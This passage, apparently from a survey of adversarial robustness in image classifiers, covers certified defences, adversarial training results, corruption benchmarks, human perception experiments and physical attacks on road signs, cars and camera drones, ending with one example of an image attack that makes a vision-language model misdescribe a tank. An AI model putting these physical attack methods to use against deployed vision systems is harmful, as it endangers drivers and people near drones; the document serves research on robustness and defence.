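Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image x, and output the label that f gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm smaller than

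R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the output. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

If σ = 0.25 and f classifies 90 per cent of the noisy copies as "cat", then R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The proof uses half-spaces, like the Gaussian argument about concentration. Shifting the image by r shifts the centre of the noise by r. Among all regions that hold 90 per cent of the noise before the shift, the one that keeps the least probability after it is a half-space with its boundary at right angles to the shift. That half-space still holds Φ(1.28 − r/0.25), which falls to one half at r = 0.32. The actual "cat" region holds at least as much, whatever its shape, so "cat" keeps its majority up to that distance.

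In practice p has to be estimated from samples. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, a tester who accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of error can conclude only that p is above 0.99993. This limits R to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74, so no certificate at this noise level covers the standard L-infinity budget. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, alters each value by a third of one grey level.

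The guarantees cover only small distances, but better attacks can't undo them. They also show that a classifier can be accurate on many photographs and have no adversarial example within a known distance of them. An ordinary classifier f usually fails under noise this strong, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

### More images, larger networks and more computing

At the end of 2020, the ranking included two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same research group. The one trained with extra photographs had a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the one trained without them had 57.14 per cent. Later groups replaced the extra photographs with up to 50 million synthetic images from generative models.

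Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, their second model of the loss under attack has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants fitted to the training runs. With images of lower quality, E is higher and extra images help less.

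They used the fits to choose better settings. The previous record network had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59 per cent, so the earlier one had been too large for its data. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71 per cent, with 93.68 per cent on unaltered images. Its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The ten-step attack used in such training makes each update require about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

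Bunzel collected the standings in July 2026. The leaders all use MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024), which is applied after training and suppresses small variations in a network's features around their averages. The figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Images and budget | Most robust network | Unaltered | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
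| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The newest entry in Bunzel's ranking dates from 2024, so better results may exist. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a very large vision transformer, trained on the web collection DataComp-1B, beat earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 points for L-infinity changes and 14.2 for L2 changes. The transformer does not lead the ranking, where 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks used no additional data.

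Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Where Bunzel could compare a robust network with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, the average drop was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.0 on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### A ceiling at 90 per cent?

In the fits by Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90 per cent. Even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The estimate extrapolates from their largest training run by a factor of almost a billion and assumes that training methods do not improve.

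To find out what might cause a ceiling, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions and then the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46 per cent. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31 per cent.

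Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 altered images as invalid, meaning that too few of the four judges could see the labelled object. In 39 per cent of these, the attack had made the image look like a different object, and most of the judges made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

So a budget of 8/255, which was allowed because it was supposed to preserve an image's content, does not always do so. Some of the remaining errors are therefore faults in the test. But the match between the two figures of about 90 per cent may be a coincidence. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at the three people would presumably have fooled them more often. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original, unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. And removing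 the invalid images closes less than a quarter of the gap between the network and a perfect score.

### Overfitting, and changes of another kind

An ordinary network can usually keep training long after it fits its training images without getting much worse on new ones. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that accuracy under attack peaks and then falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping training at the peak worked as well as nearly all the newer training algorithms of the time. In the 2020 ranking their network scored 53.42 per cent, slightly more than the 53.08 of TRADES, a popular algorithm that balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images, though their network was also wider. In the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, overfitting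 began sooner when the synthetic images were poorer.

Robust training also tends to protect only against the kind of change used in training. The accuracy of Durgule's network, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.1, fell from 72.98 to 8.35 per cent when the budget doubled. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues also failed abruptly just beyond its training budget.

A simple case shows why robustness in one norm need not carry over to another. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and 10,000 other pixels have the values 0.05 and −0.05. A classifier that uses only the first pixel fails when that pixel moves by 1, which is a change of size 1 in both the L-infinity and L2 norms. A classifier that adds up the 10,000 weak pixels fails when each moves by 0.05, which is a change of size 0.05 in L-infinity but 5 in L2. The first classifier is therefore twenty times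 as robust as the second in L-infinity but only a fifth as robust in L2. Training against L-infinity changes favours the first classifier, even though a smaller L2 change is enough to fool it.

The loss of protection against attacks not used in training varies with the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small design changes, mainly using a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts an image into patches, raised robustness to the L-infinity attacks used in training and improved generalisation to other attacks even more.

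### Which explanations gain and which lose

Adversarial training directly corrects a network's errors on adversarial examples, so its success is consistent with almost any explanation of why those errors occur. Its drawbacks and failures are more useful for distinguishing between explanations.

These results weaken the linear explanation. It describes ordinary networks well over short distances, but if it held across the whole standard budget, training against FGSM would have worked there. The results also weaken the claim that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 44 per cent in 2017 to about 75 per cent now, with the number of values per image unchanged at 3,072. Any geometric limit on robust accuracy for these images must therefore be above 75 per cent. The invalid images suggest that some of the remaining errors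 are cases where the image's content really has changed, which are also errors under the theorems' definition.

The case for a shortage of data is now stronger. Extra images raised robust accuracy by almost nine points with the design held fixed, and we would expect robust overfitting when a network has too few examples for the harder task. But the generators of the synthetic images had themselves learned from CIFAR-10, so their images can add little information about the world that the original photographs lacked. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks nevertheless reached 71.7 per cent when trained only on synthetic images. Ordinary adversarial training must therefore leave much of the information in the original photographs unused. The theorems about sample size apply to every learning method, so they do not explain that part of the shortfall.

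Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, which is consistent with the non-robust features explanation, since a network that ignores fragile but predictive patterns should make more mistakes. The trend gives less support to the idea that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Between the network of Mądry and colleagues and the current leader, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 87.3 to 93.6 per cent while robust accuracy rose by about 30 points. Much of the early loss of accuracy must therefore have come from the training methods and the data, and nobody knows how much of the remaining loss does too. Whether a pattern is fragile also depends on which perturbations are allowed, so a network trained to ignore fragile patterns under one norm may still rely on many that are fragile under another.

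These results hardly test the superposition explanation. Adversarial training changes both which features a network uses and how it stores them, and a rise in robust accuracy cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

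## Ordinary image errors and comparisons with people

Networks also fail on images that no attacker has altered. Camera noise, fog and heavy compression cause errors, and so do clear photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. If these errors and adversarial examples have a common cause, an explanation that covers only small, deliberate changes is too narrow. People handle most of these ordinary images well, so they are a natural comparison for networks. Several groups have also tested whether adversarial changes affect people at all.

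### Errors in random noise

Suppose a network labels a photograph x correctly but mislabels 1 per cent of the copies of x with added Gaussian noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues work out how close to x the nearest error should then be. If the decision boundary is flat, the errors fill everything on its far side, and the L2 distance from x to the nearest one is

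d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noise that revealed it.

Real boundaries curve, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 turned 0.1 per cent of the copies of a panda photograph into "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance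 of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38 per cent of the noisy copies would have got that label. Unless "indri" errors were very common, this example shows that the formula can be badly wrong for a single image.

For starting points that are themselves noisy, isoperimetry makes the formula an upper limit on the median distance, whatever the shape of the boundary. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one should expect given how often networks err in noise, and we don't need a strange property of the boundary to explain them. The argument doesn't explain why networks err in noise, and training on noisy images doesn't remove all of those errors. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 got 99.9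 per cent of noisy training images right but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

Testing on noisy images is also an easy way to check a claimed defence, because it doesn't require running an attack. Several published defences that relied on gradient masking did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise.

### Blur, fog and compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. They called the result ImageNet-C and asked researchers not to train on its corruptions. A network's score on each kind of corruption is its total error over the five severities, as a percentage of AlexNet's. The average over all 15 kinds is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

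For errors on corrupted images, AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9 per cent, or 55 per cent of AlexNet's 43.5 per cent. Years of progress had therefore cut errors by nearly half on clean images but by less than a quarter on corrupted ones.

Newer networks do better on ImageNet-C. *LAION-C* (2025) reports an average accuracy of around 60 per cent or higher for current models, whereas Ford and colleagues measured 38.8 per cent for an ordinary Inception V3. These figures are accuracies, so they cannot be compared with an mCE, and the two studies tested different sets of models. The recent models do much worse on the new distortions in *LAION-C*, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C may not extend to other kinds of corruption.

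A corruption that people can barely see can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy, even if nobody designed it to fool the network. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception V3 on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57 per cent accurate when they added the noise themselves, but only 10 per cent accurate on the published files, which have the same noise and light JPEG compression.

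Training a network against one kind of image change can also help it handle others. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three networks that Ford and colleagues compared on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
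|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 29 points on glass blur but lowered it by nearly 18 on fog. When contrast was reduced most severely, it lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. A plausible reason is that noise, blur and compression disturb fine detail, while fog and low contrast shrink the broad differences in brightness across an image. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail depends more on those broad differences and loses more accuracy when they fade.

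On MNIST, a network trained to resist adversarial examples was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with random noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the ordinary network was 96.9 per cent accurate and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues 78.2 per cent. With pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, the figures were 81.4 and 27.5 per cent. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but not large ones.

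Conversely, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already got past, still made networks considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or hidden parts, and cites an argument that robustness to rotations and shifts is unrelated to robustness to added adversarial changes. So far, the two kinds of robustness rise together most clearly for corruptions of fine detail, and a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

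### Photographs that nobody altered

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected clear photographs that networks misclassify. The photographs are unaltered, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The researchers downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and discarded any that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly or assigned more than 15 per cent confidence to the correct class. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925. A second filter, which limited how often the same confusion could appear, left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

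A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17 per cent of the images correctly, though ordinary networks usually get at least 90 per cent on normal photographs of the same classes. Its low score was expected, because the images were chosen from those that ResNet-50 fails on. But DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, also scored only about 2 per cent, so different designs evidently fail on many of the same images. The researchers estimated that the graduate students on the project would classify about 90 per cent correctly.

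An adversarially trained network scored 1.68 per cent, slightly less than the ordinary one. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled images raised ResNet-50's score to 11.41 per cent, and the best network in the study, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached 28.2 per cent. These networks all date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores measure how hard the photographs were for that generation of networks. Researchers still use the collection. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests vision transformers on it and on ImageNet-R, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

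Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found that networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, even when the image contained no shovel or hummingbird. In different frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

### Texture against shape

In most ImageNet photographs, snow is a good clue that a shovel is present, so using it helps a network classify ordinary test images. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Shortcuts resemble non-robust features because both help on ordinary test images, but many shortcuts are plainly visible, and changing each pixel by 4/255 could not remove a field of snow.

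The best-known experiment on shortcuts is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 63.9 per cent confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. The usual summary of such tests is the shape bias,

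N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where the two counts are the images that the network labels by shape and by texture. If a network labels 20 of 100 images by shape, 60 by texture and 20 as something else, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25 per cent. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people score about 95 per cent, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

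The network's design does not force this preference. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted so that texture no longer predicted the class, and it learned to use shape. Such training greatly improves accuracy on synthetic corruptions, but in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Reliance on texture is therefore unlikely to be the main reason networks fail on those photographs.

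More recent networks rely more on shape, though some only slightly. In 2023, a convolutional network with 86.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet had a shape bias of 41.7 per cent, and a transformer of nearly equal accuracy had 46.9 per cent. Special training can increase shape bias further. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) attributes its gains to a training schedule modelled on human development, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network came close to human shape bias after learning from a model of event-camera data. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because some take the median over classes and others pool all the images.

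Researchers also dispute whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the "texture" in these images still contains colour and pieces of outline, and that the icons people clicked to answer encouraged them to match shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds shape information in the textures. The *Visual Anagrams* study removed the foreign texture from the background and left it only on the object. This change to the images raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised that of other networks on the original test. A low score therefore shows which cue a network relies on more when the two conflict in these pictures, but it doesn't show that the network ignores shape in normal photographs.

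### A glimpse of an altered image

Texture bias suggests that people and networks use different cues. If they shared no cues, adversarial changes would look like plain noise to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made targeted changes against ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred the picture toward its edges, as the eye does. The budget was 32/255, eight times the standard for ImageNet.

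Each person saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the adversarial change upside down before adding it to the image. The flipped change kept its size and general look but altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

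The task had three versions, with different animals or vegetables, giving 91 combinations of person and version. In 61 of them, accuracy was lower with the real change than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with identical numbers of participants, so probably the same data, and gives the average rise in the error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). Part of this rise may come from changes that hide useful parts of the picture. With no time limit, 50 other people still made more errors on cats and dogs, 13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent for the control.

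In a further test, both of the answers people could choose were wrong. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. In all three versions, they chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time. Hidden detail can't explain this result, so the changes carried some information about the target class that people could use.

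### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet classifies as familiar objects. For each pattern they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

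People might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob because of its colour alone. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel", people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance for 71 per cent of the patterns, down from 94 per cent. When people chose from all 48 labels, AlexNet's label was among their five most popular answers for 63 per cent of the patterns, compared with 10.4 per cent by chance.

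These patterns are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because they were not altered photographs. A later experiment used 100 handwritten digits that an attacker had altered, and 89 per cent of its 200 participants guessed the network's wrong digit more often than chance. That measure may overstate the agreement, because it counts someone who barely beat chance the same as someone who nearly always matched the network. The attack had also changed up to 14 per cent of the pixels, often visibly.

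Dujmović and colleagues dispute the general conclusion in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot across people and images. It fell to near chance once they controlled which images and which alternative answers people saw. They attribute the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The two studies can both be right about their own images. Some attacks produce images that resemble the target class and others don't, so there may be no single rate at which people agree with networks.

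### Small changes and unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues later used much smaller changes and no time limit. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same original object, so the object itself couldn't determine the choice. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the network, minus the 50 per cent expected from guessing, across perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

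| People | The two versions | Above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 389 | One altered to look more like its true class to networks, one less | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | One altered towards a wrong class, one with the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | One altered towards one wrong class, one towards another | 5 to 7 |

Each design addresses a weakness in the others. In the first experiment, people might simply have preferred the sharper picture, and in the second, the more distorted one. In the third, they saw the same pair with two different questions, "which is more like a cat?" and "which is more like a truck?", and their answers changed with the question, which a general preference for one picture can't explain. However, these are odd questions to ask about a photograph of an omelette, and people may have understood them in different ways.

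At 2/255, half the standard perturbation budget for ImageNet, people in the third experiment agreed with the network on 52 per cent of trials. A network that had not been used to make the changes agreed on 85.3 per cent. If people and networks either detect the change or guess, then people detected it on 4 per cent of trials and the network on about 71 per cent.

### What a two-point bias can show

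The bias is good evidence that the changes mean something to people. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks alter patterns that are actually associated with the target class, and it counts against the idea that every adversarial example exploits a quirk of one network. But Veerabadran and colleagues, like Elsayed and colleagues, designed their changes to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. Nakkiran's examples, which fool one network and almost no others, would probably not influence people's choices.

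The bias is much weaker evidence that people are brittle in the way networks are. Someone who finds one omelette slightly more cat-like than another still knows that it is an omelette. When people had to name the object, they made few mistakes even with a perturbation of 16/255, whereas a network under attack gives the wrong answer. This difference most needs explaining. The large difference in sensitivity is consistent with the idea that people and networks both register the faint pattern, but people give far more weight to the visible object.

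The human figures should not be treated as the limit, though, because the researchers had no access to gradients from human brains, and all these changes were transfer attacks from a very different system. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with unlimited time might be robust, perhaps because of feedback connections that most networks lack, or might be vulnerable to changes that nobody yet knows how to compute. Making networks robust would not necessarily settle the matter, since *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that a robust network can still sort images differently from people. A fairer test would build the attack from people's own answers, adjusting each image over many trials towards whatever misled them most.

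## Printed objects, vehicles and deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker directly edits the pixel values in the file the network reads. An attacker targeting a car or drone can usually change only an object in front of its camera. Printing, distance, angle, lighting and the camera itself then alter the pattern before it reaches the network. Distance alone can wipe out a fine pattern. When a sign is four times as far away, each pixel covers the area that 16 pixels covered before. If the pattern raised or lowered each of those 16 pixel values by ε at random, the single pixel that replaces them changes by only about ε/4.

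### From printed photographs to road signs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone from roughly straight above, and ran the cropped photos through an Inception v3 classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when pixel changes were limited to 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

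| Attack | Altered files | Photos of unaltered printouts | Photos of altered printouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3 | 79.8 | 36.4 |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 28.4 | 72.9 | 49.0 |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0 | 71.1 | 60.0 |

FGSM was as effective on printed images as on digital files. The attack towards the least likely label was the most damaging on files but the least damaging on printouts. At a perturbation size of 4/255, it lowered accuracy on photos of the printouts by only one point, from 76.8 to 75.8 per cent. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

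An attacker can do better by including the printer and camera in the search for a perturbation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested six printed images with perturbation budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, and found that printing undid ordinary FGSM and PGD changes. The researchers then computed the loss from the network's output on the photographed version, and passed the gradient back as if printing and photography had left the image unchanged. Many of the resulting attacks made the network misclassify all six images. The test was small and used only one phone, but it shows that the printer and camera are not a reliable defence.

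An object that people see from all sides needs a pattern that works under many conditions at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore maximised an average,

E[ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ·D(t(x′), t(x)) ],

where l is the target label, D measures the visible difference between two images, λ is the price of that difference, and the average runs over random viewing conditions t. For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface, and t produces a picture of it at some random distance, rotation and lighting, with camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The search draws new conditions at every step and follows the average gradient, so a change that helps from only one angle counts for little. The wider the range of conditions, the larger the change usually has to be.

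"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested a 3D-printed turtle with a texture designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. In 100 photos from different viewpoints, the model classified it as a rifle in 82, as something else wrong in 16 and as a turtle in 2. A printed baseball designed to be classified as espresso got that label in 59 photos, another wrong label in 31 and the correct one in 10. The model classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

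Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to stop signs, using both real photographs of signs and simulated changes. They penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and confined the pattern to a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti. The stickers are plainly visible, so the attack relies on drivers ignoring them rather than on the perturbation having a small norm.

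Eykholt and colleagues' first classifier labelled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from a moving car. A second classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 80", the intended target, in 80 per cent of the stationary tests and 87.5 per cent of the frames. But the researchers had built both classifiers, knew their weights, cropped the sign out of each picture by hand and drove at no more than 20 mph. When they cropped less carefully, the average rates fell to 70 and 60 per cent.

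A car also has to find the sign in a whole street scene, which requires a detector, not just a classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that such signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a quick succession of claims and counterclaims about physical attacks in those years. Eykholt and colleagues soon adapted their stickers to fool YOLO, a widely used detector, but they attacked a research model rather than a car.

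### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on commercially sold cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025. They used four of the following five models, but do not say which four: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the adapted sticker attack, and generated the patterns using two openly available detectors. Then they drove each car past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the empty roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

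Not every car recognises both signs, so there were five combinations of car and sign, and 30 set-ups. Two set-ups fooled the car in all three runs and the other 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. In the original papers, the same attacks transferred to unfamiliar detectors 51.6 per cent of the time on average. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of a single car, and neither pattern source worked on that car's speed-limit function. One of the two used an attack with a published transfer rate of 18.9 per cent, so laboratory figures can also underestimate how well an attack works on a particular product.

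Part of the gap may come from how cars combine detections over time. Published success rates usually average over video frames, and Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote among frames. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept treating the sign as present until they had passed its position, so a single correct detection is enough to defeat an attack that hides a sign from them.

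Suppose the approach to a sign contains m intervals, each long enough for the car to store a detection, and the attack works in interval j with probability f_j. If the intervals are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m,

while the chance of making the car see a sign that isn't there is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

If an attack succeeds half the time in each of five intervals, it hides a sign in all five only 3 per cent of the time, but makes a fake sign appear in at least one 97 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues tested the three hiding attacks at distances of up to 30 metres on the research detectors they were designed for, and used a version of the first formula to estimate their effect over a whole approach. Both columns are percentages.

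| Attack, by year of publication | Average success per frame | Estimated success over the approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| 2019 | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| 2022 | 47.5 | 5.2 |

The 2018 attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so it failed over the approach as a whole. On research detectors that the three attacks were not designed for, their average success rate was 39.1 per cent when counted by frame but 12.6 per cent when counted by approach, which is much closer to the result on the cars.

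Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The only car without it recognises stop signs and resisted all six attacks on them, while the car that two attacks fooled does remember stop signs. If memory mattered most, one would expect the opposite. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the research models for most patterns to transfer, but their designs are secret, so outsiders can't check. The formula also assumes that success in one interval is independent of success in the next, whereas on the cars each set-up either always worked or always failed.

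The finding of a low success rate has other limits. The researchers ran all the tests on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, when a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres. At 30 mph it takes just over two seconds, which gives a car that remembers signs far fewer chances to detect one, so the tests may understate how often the attacks would succeed at road speed. The researchers also tried only attacks that hide signs, which they found harder in their analysis than making fake ones appear. For the 2019 attack on unfamiliar detectors, they estimate 64.2 per cent success for fake signs and 12.4 per cent for hidden ones. They say their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts the total sales of five brands, one of which they did not test.

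### A drone that follows too closely

Feedback can also help an attacker. Camera drones that follow a person usually draw a box around the target in each frame and fly to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap* (2025), Xie, Fakih and colleagues describe a patterned umbrella that makes the tracking network draw the box too small. The drone responds as if the person were moving away and flies closer. The umbrella then fills more of the next frame, so the researchers designed the pattern to work at a range of distances.

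Xie and colleagues built a drone with a tracking network they knew fully, and every attack brought it close enough for someone to catch it, disrupt its sensors or make it crash. They also report pulling in three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, in demonstrations that ended in a capture or a crash. Unlike the sign attacks, this one has an obvious user, since someone being stalked by a drone has a reason to bring it down. Xie and colleagues argue that making the drone lose its target would achieve less, because the operator could select the target again.

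### What vision-language models report seeing

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. An attacker can change only the image so that the model describes something else. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, shows an open model describing a military tank as an ambulance.

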